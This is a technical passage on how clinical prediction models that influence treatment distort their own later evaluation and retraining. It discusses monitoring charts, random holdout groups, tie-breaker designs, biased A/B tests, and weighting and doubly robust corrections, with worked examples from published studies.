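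Using untreated patients to learn about everyone requires one of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that once the analyst accounts for the prediction and the other recorded factors, doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to how patients would fare without treatment. The assumption fails if doctors notice something that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looks.

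Under the alternative, time-constant selection bias, doctors can use such information as long as its effect stays the same. Suppose patients with a 40% prediction have a 40% risk, but doctors leave the healthier-looking ones untreated and only 30% of those have the outcome. If the rate among the untreated later falls to 20% and the 10-point gap has not changed, the risk for the whole group has fallen to 30%. The bias cancels out because the chart measures change. But if doctors have become better at picking out the healthier patients, the rate among the untreated could fall by the same amount without any drift.

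Feng and colleagues tested what happens when this second assumption fails. In their simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded factor just when the risks changed, and the chart's chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%. They consider this unlikely in practice because it would require doctors to know exactly when performance had decayed. That seems too optimistic, because a pandemic or a new treatment guideline can change the patients and the doctors' habits in the same month.

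The chart is also least useful where a trusted model has the most influence on treatment. Under Sharp, doctors treat the whole high-risk group, leaving no untreated patients in whom the chart could show a change in risk. If doctors treated 90% of the group, 50 people would remain untreated. The overall outcome rate would be 17.5%, but the rate among those 50 would still be about 40%, which would point to treatment as the explanation. In simulations by Feng and colleagues where the change in risk was concentrated in high-risk patients, the alarm came much later when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% than when they ignored the model. The researchers suggest adding other data or, where ethical, randomly choosing some patients to receive no recommendation.

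Refitting can also delay or prevent a monitoring alarm. After a large simulated change in the risks, the typical alarm came 80 patients later for a continually updated model than for a fixed one. After a small change, the updated model often recovered before the chart could detect a problem, and fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm. A late alarm is a good sign if the updates have tracked real drift. Feng and colleagues also require separate data for refitting and monitoring, since otherwise past outcomes would influence both the predictions and the test of them.

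They applied the chart to 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They first trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, kept it fixed, and began monitoring it in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, and the shape of the chart suggested the change had begun in May. They then tried refitting the model after every 10 patients, with monitoring starting in October 2020, and the chart raised no alarm. The AUC, which had fallen to 0.59 early in the pandemic, recovered to 0.63.

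This case is a better test of detecting drift than of distinguishing it from feedback, because Feng and colleagues ran the model on old records and no doctor had seen its predictions. They list several possible causes for the alarm: a different mix of surgical patients, the effects of the virus on patients' health, and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The last could have changed which patients went untreated, and so broken the assumption the chart relies on. An alarm shows that something has changed and roughly when, but people still have to find out what.

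### Evidence from models in use

Most of the evidence about diagnosing feedback comes from simulations, some of which use real records, but deployed systems show that the conditions for feedback exist. Feng and colleagues describe TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital. Clinicians' willingness to engage with its alerts depended on their earlier experience with them. A system like this changes the outcomes it predicts, and the size of the change depends on how much clinicians trust it. Drift also has practical consequences. ACP Internist reports that the first wave of Covid-19 altered sepsis alert patterns and that one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off.

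A good observational study would follow a model through deployment and at least one refit, recording who was treated and including an estimate of untreated risk. Published accounts rarely cover a refit. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 publications describing 56 models that had gone into clinical use. Only seven of the models had been updated, and the time from development to update was reported for only one. Impact was assessed in some way for 38 models, and 11 of those assessments included a calibration check. These figures cover only published work, and hospitals may update models without reporting it. Even so, there is little direct evidence of how often feedback misleads an update in practice.

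Regulators have differed over how much evidence an updated model needs. Liley and colleagues reported in 2021 that European countries treated an updated score as a new tool, which would need its own evaluation. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed allowing models to change after approval if the developer monitored their performance. Liley and colleagues called this "potentially seriously flawed". Monitoring based on ordinary records would favour replacing Sharp with Refitted.

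According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for publishing studies of prediction models, does not require authors to report how predictions and the treatments that follow them might affect later performance. Someone judging a model update from the published report may therefore have to ask the hospital how many flagged patients its doctors treated and what happened to those left untreated.

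## Keeping a random group outside the model's influence

A hospital can get direct evidence of patients' risk without the model from a holdout group, whose care the model doesn't influence. Liley and colleagues suggested this in 2021 as one of several remedies for naive retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) works out when such a group is worthwhile and how large it should be.

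### Running a holdout group

Before sending out scores, the hospital randomly picks a group from all the patients the model would cover. Doctors get no scores for these patients and treat them as they would without the model. The patients can still receive any treatment the hospital offers. They stay in the group whatever their doctors decide, because those decisions are part of usual practice. Once the outcomes are known, analysts fit the next model to this group alone. They draw a new group for the next round so that the same patients don't keep going without scores.

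Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would draw the random group as late in the round as possible, so that its data are still current when the new model is introduced. But if the model predicts admissions over most of a year, the draw has to be early enough to follow the group for that long.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the group. A simple random sample represents the population best. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random is less reliable, because the chosen places may be unusual. Asking for volunteers is worse, because people who volunteer tend to differ from those who don't, and a model fitted to them may work badly for everyone else.

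One advantage of holding out whole clinics is that their doctors don't see the model's scores. A doctor who sees scores for most patients may learn what the model flags and start treating held-out patients accordingly, so the model still influences their care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate doctors for held-out patients where that is ethically acceptable.

Analysts can also use the same group to score models. After the outcomes are in, they compute what Sharp would have predicted from the features recorded at the start. They can use every member for this, because Sharp was fitted to older data. Scoring a new model on the same people it was fitted to would reward overfitting, so analysts can split the group into fifths, fit on four, score on the remaining one and rotate. If they try many candidate models, they should also set some people aside until they have chosen one,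 because picking the best of many scores also fits the choice to the data.

Comparing the random group's outcome rate with everyone else's also measures the model's effect. In the two-group example, the rate would be 25% in the random group and 12.5% among everyone else.

### Why untreated people are no substitute

People who received a score but no treatment are not a reliable substitute for a random group. Under Sharp, the high-risk group contains no such people, and where doctors do leave some high-risk people untreated, they usually have reasons. Suppose half of the 500 high-risk people are frail, with a 60% risk, and half are sturdy, with a 20% risk, but the records don't show who is frail. Doctors treat all the frail people and 200 of the sturdy ones. The 50 left untreated have the outcome 20% of the time, half the group's true average of 40%. A model fitted to them would predict 20%,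 which is not above the treatment threshold, and doctors would stop treating anyone in the group. Reweighting the untreated cases can correct this only if the records show why doctors left those people untreated.

Because usual practice can include treatment, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also consider using treated people's records to rebuild the risk without the model as

Σ P(outcome | features, treatment) × P(treatment | features, no score),

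where the sum covers being treated and not being treated. A survey of doctors could supply the second factor, by asking what they would do without a score. But if doctors follow the score closely, nearly everyone with given features gets the same treatment, and the data lack one of the two outcome rates the sum needs. Unrecorded facts such as frailty distort the rates as well.

Some people form a natural holdout group, such as the patients of doctors who choose not to use the score. This group works as a holdout if those doctors and their patients are typical.

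### How many people the two-group example needs

To find out whether Sharp or Flat is closer to the risk without the model, an analyst can subtract Sharp's squared error from Flat's for each held-out person. A high-risk person who has the outcome contributes 0.75² − 0.60² = 0.2025, and one who doesn't contributes 0.25² − 0.40² = −0.0975. Over the whole population, these differences average 0.0225 with a standard deviation of about 0.122. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, in a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the required number is

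(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.122 / 0.0225)² ≈ 230.

About 115 of these people will be high-risk. Treatment would have cut their risk by 25 points, so about 29 of them will have an outcome that treatment would have prevented.

The cost depends on the question:

| Question | High-risk people held out | Total held out | Extra outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the high-risk group's risk without the model higher than the 15% in the records? | about 25 | about 50 | about 6 |
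| Does Sharp or Flat have the better Brier score? | about 115 | about 230 | about 29 |
| Does Sharp or Refitted have the better Brier score? | about 125 | about 250 | about 31 |

The question in the top row needs the smallest random group because 40% and 15% are so far apart. It is also often the most useful, since the answer shows whether the drop in the records came from treatment or from drift. A group of 230 would be enough for a rough refit too, because its estimate of the high-risk group's risk would typically fall within 9 points of 40% and so stay safely above the treatment threshold.

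A group of 230 is nearly a quarter of a population of 1,000, but the calculation doesn't depend on population size. With 100,000 people, using the same size group would still lose about 29 outcomes, while wrongly replacing Sharp with Refitted would lose 12,500 in a single round.

### Balancing the group against everyone else

A larger group gives everyone outside it a better model, and each additional member goes without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of holding out n of N people as

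total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a held-out person, and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone scored by a model fitted to n people. Cost can mean cases of the disease. If k₂ falls as n grows, by less with each added person, and eventually drops below k₁, exactly one size for the held-out group is best. When a model's excess cost per person shrinks as 1/n, the best size grows as the square root of the population size N, so a population 100 times larger needs a held-out group only about 10 times larger.

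They also ask whether to have a holdout group at all, and compare four main strategies over many rounds. The holdout strategy refits the model on a fresh holdout group each time, the no-update strategy keeps the first model permanently, and the third strategy is naive retraining. The fourth, the oracle, is a hypothetical benchmark in which analysts can obtain outcomes under usual practice without withholding anyone's score.

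The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The patients and their risks drift gradually, but enough to matter.
- A model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- People arrive independently and at a steady rate.
- The cost of a score, meaning the events it fails to prevent compared with a perfect score, is proportional to its mean squared distance from the risk without the model.

Under these assumptions, the holdout strategy's total cost can grow as slowly as N to the power 2/3, while the no-update and naive strategies' costs grow at least in proportion to N. If the population becomes 1,000 times larger, the holdout strategy's cost need only rise about 100-fold, but this requires the hospital to hold out 10 times as many people per round and refit 10 times as often. If the hospital refits on a fixed schedule instead, drift between refits makes even the oracle's cost grow in proportion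 to N. As N grows, the ratio of the holdout strategy's cost to the oracle's then approaches 1, while the other strategies' costs remain higher by some multiple.

The last assumption is the weakest, because Flat is further than Sharp from the risk without the model, yet both lead to the same number of outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues relax the assumption considerably, but still require every inaccuracy to do some harm. Where doctors act on a threshold, an old model can therefore stay harmless for longer than the theorem implies. By contrast, naive retraining in the two-group example leads to 125 extra outcomes per 1,000 people in every second round, however large the population.

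### Estimating the best size

The hard part of choosing n is estimating k₂(n), the cost of using models that don't exist yet. A hospital could score some patients with deliberately undertrained models and record the outcomes, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this ethically doubtful and expensive. They would mostly measure how prediction error falls with sample size in existing data, then convert error into cost using a few direct estimates or expert opinion.

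Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues offer two algorithms, both of which use the estimates so far to choose which group size to examine next. The parametric algorithm assumes that k₂(n) follows a power law, an⁻ᵇ + c. The emulation algorithm fits a flexible curve to the total cost and examines sizes where an improvement is expected. In simulations, the parametric algorithm was more precise when the power law held. When the true curve had a bump, its estimate fell between two low points in the total cost, far from the best size. The researchers suggest running both algorithms if in doubt and using the emulation result if they disagree. They also advise erring towards a larger group, because costs can rise steeply when the group is too small.

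The main application is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors can use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it. The calculation uses a hypothetical population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a refit every five years, so N, the number of pregnancies between refits, is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest predicted risk. For women in the held-out group, they decide without the score, about as well as they would by following national guidelines.

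The parametric algorithm estimated the best holdout size as 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 cases expected over the five years. The emulation algorithm estimated 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The two sizes differ by about 3,000 women but the expected totals differ by only 8 cases, so the exact size hardly matters within this range. Either group is about 3% of the women.

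The harm to the held-out women also seems modest. Holding out 10,271 women would lead to about 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia if the rate under usual practice is 2.35%, or about 16 if it is 2.2%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give both rates. These figures are only illustrative. They used synthetic data for the learning curve because the original ASPRE data were unavailable, and aspirin cuts risk by 63% in their formulas but to 63% of its original level in their text.

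### Whether it is right to withhold a score

A held-out patient goes without a useful score so that other people can have a better one later. Chislett and colleagues point out that a doctor with access to an accurate score ordinarily has a duty to consider it. Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but the group would then consist of volunteers rather than a random sample. Consent also wouldn't justify exposing people to serious harm.

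Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout group confines the harm to its members, while the alternatives leave the whole population with inaccurate scores. They say there is an ethical imperative to at least consider using one. Chislett and colleagues largely agree, arguing that doing what is best for each patient individually can leave all patients with a worse model.

Suppose now that the outcome in the two-group example is death, and that everyone knows the treatment works. The reply still holds against naive retraining, since the holdout group's 29 extra deaths are far fewer than the 125 in each round with Refitted. But the hospital could simply keep Sharp, and then the reply fails, because the holdout group would lead to those 29 deaths without preventing any. If there has been no drift, or if the high-risk group's risk has fallen from 40% to 30%, the holdout group changes no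 treatment decision, because doctors would still treat everyone at high risk. If the low-risk group's risk has risen above 20%, ordinary records will show it, since doctors using Sharp leave that group untreated. A holdout group could change decisions only by showing that high-risk people no longer need treatment, which would spare them side effects and expense but save no lives.

It is more convincing when treatment is scarce. If a hospital can treat only 500 people and drift has changed who is most at risk, an outdated model sends treatment to the wrong patients, and some die as a result. It is also more convincing when usual practice is nearly as good as the score. Held-out pregnant women can still get aspirin under the guidelines, whereas usual practice in the two-group example treats nobody.

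Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge such a limit. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, k₁ is infinite, and the hospital has to accept a less accurate model. They consider holdout groups easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where existing practice often identifies cases well and a missed case is not life-threatening.

### Designs that withhold less

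Randomising only the borderline cases can reduce the harm. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) describes a scheme in which everyone above an upper cutoff gets the treatment, nobody below a lower cutoff does, and people in between are assigned at random. Widening the middle band gives more information but reduces the short-term benefit. If treatment always cut risk to 37.5% of its untreated level, as it does for the high-risk group, it would lower a 22% risk by about 14 points and a 40% risk by 25 points, so withholding it from the lower-risk person would do less harm. Lenders can do something similar by approving some applicants they would otherwise reject.

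Randomizing only within a band around the threshold provides less information for refitting a model. In the two-group example, a band from 15% to 25% would contain nobody, so it would provide no data on Sharp's 40%. With a continuous score, the band shows whether the threshold is in the right place, but the untreated risk of people far above it has to be extrapolated. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) bases its analysis on a regression model because treatment outside the band is not random.

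The three-level scheme isn't always the most informative for a given short-term benefit either. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) finds strong advantages in other designs when scores are unevenly spread or the organisation cannot treat half the people. If a higher score must never lower someone's chance of treatment, there is always an optimal design with just two levels, a lower chance below some cutoff and a higher one above it. Such a design may leave some of the people at highest risk untreated, which a hospital would hope to avoid by randomising only borderline cases.

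Another option is to stagger the rollout. If staff can be trained only clinic by clinic, the hospital can randomize the order and use the waiting clinics as a holdout group. The holdout then causes no loss beyond what the delay would have caused anyway. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. This raises the number of people needed from 230 to about 690, and the number of extra outcomes from 29 to about 86.

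A staggered rollout also supplies its data at the start, before much drift has occurred. When the hospital later replaces one model with another, the clinics waiting for the new model are still using the old one, so their data no longer show patients' risk without it. To measure that risk, the hospital would have to switch the model off in some clinics, and care would then depend on where patients live.

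### Live tests that share training data

Technology companies usually compare algorithms with an A/B test, a live experiment that gives each user one of two versions at random. Random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if both versions keep retraining on data pooled from both groups.

Suppose a hospital tests naive retraining against having no model, with half its patients in each arm. The retraining arm starts with Sharp, and analysts refit its model after every round on the latest records from both arms. Among high-risk patients, 15% have the outcome in the retraining arm and 40% in the control arm. The pooled rate is 27.5%, above the threshold, so the refitted model keeps prompting treatment. In the test, naive retraining prevents 125 outcomes per 1,000 people. When the hospital then adopts it for everyone, it loses the control arm, which had unintentionally served as a holdout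 group. Without those untreated records, Sharp and Refitted begin to alternate, and the average benefit halves.

With a different control arm, the test gives the wrong result. Suppose the doctors in that arm, who have no model, treat a random 55% of high-risk patients, so that 26.25% of the arm's high-risk patients have the outcome. The pooled rate across both arms is 20.6%, still just above the threshold, so naive retraining looks better in the test, with an outcome rate of 15% against 26.25%. Without a control arm, naive retraining would average 27.5%, which is worse than the doctors' rate.

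Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this problem symbiosis bias. They found signs of it on a large recommender system, in a test that assigned whole countries to either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. In countries that kept the old algorithm, people whose tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries also consumed more recent content. This evidence is a correlation, as they acknowledge, but training data leaking between the groups would produce the same pattern.

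They also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items and compared three ways of separating the algorithms: assigning clusters of similar users together, training each algorithm only on its own users' data, and dividing the items between the algorithms as well. All three reduced the bias. In the setting they report, dividing both users and items worked best and clustering least well. But clustering avoided a new bias that the other two can create when having less data or fewer items harms one algorithm's performance more than the other's.

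Si (2023) tried reweighting the data instead, in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*. Suppose half the users are in each arm, and 60% of records of some kind come from the treatment arm. Those records get a weight of 1.2 in training the treatment model and 0.8 in training the control model. With accurate weights, each model learns from all the records but effectively trains on the mix of data its own arm produced.

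Si simulated a video site with two algorithms that differed slightly in the weight they gave to finishing a video over watching for longer. Si ran 100 tests with 1.28 million users each. The table shows the results for the share of short videos that users saw. The last column comes from tests of two identical algorithms, where a 5% significance test should report a difference about 5% of the time.

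| Training during the test | Average bias (percentage points) | Standard deviation between tests (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| None, models frozen | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| On each arm's own data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| On weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Splitting the data nearly removes the bias, but an ordinary significance test then finds a difference between identical algorithms 94% of the time. The two models train on different records and come to differ by chance. Everyone in an arm gets the same model, so a million users provide far fewer than a million independent observations. Weighting reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. When only 20% of users were in the treatment arm, splitting was slightly more biased than pooling (−1.9 points versus 1.7).

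Waiting may not help either. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a system that stops using one of its two features. In the simulation, the resulting error disappears after a day if the model trains only on the previous day's data. But if an A/B test keeps running the two-feature version and both versions train on the same log, the error persists in the one-feature version.

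*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between sharing and splitting data in online advertising, where a model chooses an advertisement and bids for the space. Each model trains on its own records, plus those of its rival's records where the two models' choices of advertisement and price roughly match. In a live system, versions of this filter stayed closer to an interference-free reference model than either full sharing or full splitting did. The best tolerance for mismatches varied with the setting.

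These methods are meant to estimate how each algorithm would perform if it were the only one used on the whole population. None of them estimates what the risk would be without the model, so a hospital choosing whom to treat would still need a holdout group.

Companies often care only about which algorithm is better, and a test that pools the algorithms' data can sometimes show that. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies algorithms that must choose between trying options to learn about them and using the option that looks best so far. When two such algorithms share data, one that experiments too much still loses, so the test ranks it correctly. But an algorithm that experiments too little can learn from its rival's experiments, and may win the test even though it is worse.

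Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for companies that increase a new algorithm's share of users in steps. If giving more users to the apparent winner makes the overall results worse, the winner may depend on its rival's data. In the hospital's test against having no model, this check works only near the end of the rollout. With 75% of patients in the retraining arm, the outcome rate across all high-risk patients falls to 21%, which shows no sign of a problem. Above 80%, the pooled data contain too few untreated records to keep the pooled rate over the threshold, and the alternation begins. With 90% of patients there, the rate averages 29%.

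## Correcting the evaluation when there is no holdout group

A hospital that never set up a holdout group can't create one from old records. It may still be able to estimate how its model would have scored if its predictions hadn't influenced anyone's care, but it needs something in place of random selection. This could be a full account of why doctors treated some patients and not others, a log of past predictions, or an extra measurement.

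### Weighting the untreated patients

The simplest method uses only ordinary treatment records. Suppose doctors using Sharp treat only 400 of the 500 high-risk people because appointments run out, and chance decides which 100 go untreated. About 40 of those 100 have the outcome. Every high-risk person had a one-in-five chance of going untreated, so an evaluator can leave out the treated people and count each untreated high-risk person five times. The weighted records then contain 500 high-risk people and about 200 outcomes, as they would have before any model was in use. The low-risk people all went untreated, so each counts once.

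For any set of features, let e(X) be the chance that a person with features X goes untreated. The corrected Brier score of a model f is then

(1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² / e(Xᵢ),

where the sum runs over untreated people only and n counts everyone. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

| Brier score computed from | Sharp | Flat | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's recorded outcomes | 0.145 | 0.1375 | 0.126 |
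| Untreated people, unweighted | 0.115 | 0.1375 | 0.125 |
| Untreated people, weighted | 0.165 | 0.1875 | 0.196 |

The recorded outcomes rank the models in reverse. Dropping the treated people puts Sharp first again but leaves Refitted ahead of Flat, because five-sixths of the remaining people are low-risk and Refitted's mistakes are all in the high-risk group. Weighting restores the correct order and the pre-deployment scores.

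Another quick remedy is to keep everyone and add a column to the model's inputs recording who received treatment. Coston and colleagues tried this on simulated data, and it did not properly correct for the treatment's effect. It can't work in the two-group example either if doctors follow Sharp exactly, because the treatment column would be a copy of the risk-group column.

### When the weights fail

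Now suppose doctors leave untreated the 100 high-risk people who look healthiest, and only 20% of them have the outcome. The records don't include how healthy anyone looked, so the evaluator still gives each of these 100 people a weight of 5. The weighted records now contain 100 high-risk outcomes instead of 200. Sharp scores 0.145, Flat 0.1375 and Refitted 0.126, so the reversal is back, and the evaluator could not tell this from the records.

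Weighting therefore depends on conditional exchangeability, which means that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for treatment that also bear on the outcome. Feng and colleagues' monitoring chart can rely on the same assumption. Recording more facts makes it more plausible, and Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) point out in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* that the evaluator can use facts the model doesn't use. Suppose again that half the high-risk people are frail (60% risk if untreated) and half are sturdy (20%). Doctors leave 25 frail and 75 sturdy people untreated, and 30 of these 100 have the outcome. An evaluator who doesn't know who is frail would put the group's untreated risk at 30%. Knowing this lets the evaluator give each frail person a weight of 10 and each sturdy person a weight of 3⅓, which brings the estimate back to 40%.

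The second assumption, called positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. The correction works here only because doctors left some frail people untreated. If they had treated them all, no weight could represent that group. The correction is also unreliable when the chance of going untreated is small. If only 10 high-risk people, chosen at random, had gone untreated instead of 100, each would count 50 times, and Flat would beat Sharp by luck about one time in six.

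Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since nobody needs a risk score for them. That is reasonable for decisions that were certain before the model was in use. But if doctors follow Sharp exactly, the score itself makes treatment of the high-risk group certain, and leaving that group out would remove everyone whose care the model changed.

### Combining two estimates

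The evaluator can also model the untreated outcomes directly, by learning from untreated people how large the model's squared error tends to be for each kind of patient, then averaging that over everyone. Call this expected error h(X). A doubly robust estimate combines it with the weights. For each person it takes

h(X) + (1 / e(X)) × (actual squared error − h(X)),

leaving out the second part for people who received treatment, and averages the results.

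With 100 high-risk people untreated at random, Sharp's correct score for that group is 0.24. If the evaluator mistakenly thinks their chance of going untreated was one in four, weighting alone gives 0.192. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.24 if h is right, because the corrections then average zero. If h is wrong, say 0.22, but the weights are right, the corrections average 0.02 and bring the estimate back to 0.24. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.236. But the method does not correct for unrecorded reasons for treatment. If the untreated people are unusually healthy, h and the weighted errors are both based on those same people, so they will be consistent with each other but wrong.

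Boyer and colleagues tested the corrections in simulations where they knew the truth. In the first, they wanted to predict what a numerical outcome would be without treatment, but about half the people in the data had received a treatment that lowered it. One model ignored treatment, while the other gave untreated people inverse probability weights. On recorded outcomes, the model that ignored treatment seemed better, with a mean squared error of 2.9 against 5.5. But its true error in predicting untreated outcomes was 3.6, compared with 1.0 for the weighted model. The weighted evaluation recovered both true errors. In a second simulation, the true AUC was 0.784. Ordinary scoring gave 0.742, and weighting with a faulty model of who gets treated gave 0.762. The doubly robust estimate, using the same faulty model, was 0.782.

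Boyer and colleagues then applied the methods to statins, which lower cholesterol, using data from 4,149 participants in an American heart study. During follow-up, 288 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event. Some participants also started statins during that time. The researchers fitted two models to half the data, an ordinary one and one weighted to predict the ten-year risk without statins, and scored both on the other half.

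| Brier score computed from | Ordinary model | Model of risk without statins |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Modelled error, h | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.090 | 0.087 |

All three corrections reverse the ranking, which fits the simulation. But the doubly robust scores differ by only 0.003, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.006, so they are weak evidence for the reversal. The corrected scores also differ from one another more than they should, which Boyer and colleagues take as a sign that at least one of the supporting models is wrong. Nobody knows the participants' true risks without statins, so we can't tell which from the data.

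The evaluation method can change which model appears better. In the child welfare data from Allegheny County, one model did better on the recorded outcomes and another on the doubly robust estimate, while the uninvestigated cases alone suggested a tie. The method can also change whether a model appears fair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will appear to raise more false alarms for boys. In the county data, the counterfactual model looked badly calibrated by race on recorded outcomes because black families were more likely to be investigated. On the doubly robust estimate, it was well calibrated for both black and white families.

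### Treatment that starts partway through

Patients often start treatment months after a prediction. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend weighting to this case. To estimate performance without treatment, they stop following each patient when treatment begins. They then weight each remaining patient by the inverse of that patient's chance of having stayed untreated so far, given their medical history up to that point. A patient with an 80% chance of staying untreated at each of three visits has a 51% chance of remaining untreated after all three, and so gets a weight of about two.

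Scoring the model only on patients who never started treatment overrepresents early deaths, because someone who dies in the first month has had little opportunity to start. In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, this approach made a correct model look badly calibrated and no better than predicting the average risk for everyone, while weighting gave the right answer. When they deliberately broke the weighting method's assumptions, its estimates became biased, but they were still less biased than those from never-treated patients alone in 58 of 64 comparisons.

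The real-data example used records of 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver transplant. The models predicted each person's risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. After weighting, both predictions were close to the estimated rates, with observed-to-expected ratios of 0.98 and 1.06. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant (c-index 0.75) but poorly by their risk with one (0.56). An ordinary evaluation that pooled everyone would have missed this difference, which matters for allocating livers because the benefit of a transplant is the gap between the two risks.

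A hospital that repeats such an evaluation every month also has to choose a monitoring criterion and a source of data. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts readmission, combining three criteria with two sources of data. The criterion affected which assumptions the hospital needed, how quickly the procedure detected a problem and how easy the result was to interpret.

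### Learning from logged predictions

If a hospital has stored every prediction alongside the patient's features and outcome, an analyst can try to learn what the predictions themselves do. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, fit a second model that takes both the features and the logged prediction as inputs. Its target is

E[Y | X = x, do(prediction = ŷ)],

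the average outcome for people with features x if they were given the prediction ŷ. With this function, an analyst could insert a new model's predictions and forecast the results before anyone used it.

Usually the analyst can't estimate this function from the log. A model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so under Sharp every high-risk person has a logged prediction of 40%. Of these people, 15% had the outcome, but the log has no data on what would have happened after a prediction of 15%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when predictions are deterministic, no amount of data solves this problem without further assumptions about how features and predictions affect outcomes.

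Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the log is enough to correct the evaluation. The most dependable is one where predictions contain some randomness, for example because an organisation adds noise to protect privacy. The log can then be used to evaluate any new model whose predictions the old system had some chance of issuing to the same people. However, a lender that added randomness on purpose would have to set some applicants' interest rates by chance, which the researchers say current regulation does not allow.

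The log can also be enough if the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the outcome is 0.6x − 0.5ŷ, and the model predicts ŷ = x². The recorded outcomes then follow 0.6x − 0.5x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of x is linear, the x² term must come from the prediction, so the prediction's coefficient is −0.5. If the model had predicted ŷ = x, the outcomes would follow 0.1x, and any two coefficients that add up to 0.1 would fit equally well.

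In the remaining situation, predictions fall into a few categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but receive different labels, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff shows the label's effect. To apply this estimate to people far from the cutoff, the analyst has to assume the label has the same effect on everyone.

In experiments that added simulated feedback to census data, including the logged prediction made forecasts robust to a change of model when any one of the three conditions held, but made forecasts for a new model worse when none did. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the method for small updates, because it relies more on the assumptions when the new model differs greatly from the old one. A hospital that overwrites last year's scores can't use the method, so storing them is worthwhile even without a plan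 to use them.

### Asking doctors before they see the score

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, prove that an analyst can't determine the risk patients would face without the model from the features and outcomes of a single deployment unless they add further assumptions. They suggest that doctors record the treatment they intend to give before seeing the score, then see it and decide as usual. The analyst can then calculate the risk without the model by averaging the risks with and without treatment, weighting each by how often doctors intended it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would get these weights from a survey of doctors, whereas here doctors answer about real patients as they arrive.

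Suppose a fifth of the high-risk group goes untreated by chance, so the records contain both a 15% risk with treatment and a 40% risk without it. If doctors would have treated 30% of the group without seeing a score, the group's risk without the model is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 40% = 32.5%. Weighting would have given 40%, the risk if nobody were treated, which is too high when doctors would have treated some patients anyway.

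The same approach can test an update before it goes live. One doctor sees the proposed model's score and records what they would prescribe, while a colleague who hasn't seen it treats the patient. Boeken and colleagues define the retraining effect as the average outcome under the new model minus the average under the old one. The effect of replacing Sharp with Refitted is 0.125. In their simulated example, a first model cut the outcome rate from about a half to about 3%. They estimated that a naive refit would raise the rate by 47 percentage points, which was enough reason to reject it before use.

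For the calculation to be valid, the score must affect the outcome only through treatment, and the records must include anything else that influences both treatment and outcome. Every treatment doctors intend must also occur among similar patients in the records. The simulated example breaks this last condition. Everyone the first model flagged was treated, so their untreated risk had to be estimated by extending a curve fitted to lower-risk people. That can work in a simulation with a smooth curve, but a hospital could not check it. Doctors who have used a score for years may also have absorbed its advice, in which case their intentions no longer represent usual practice.

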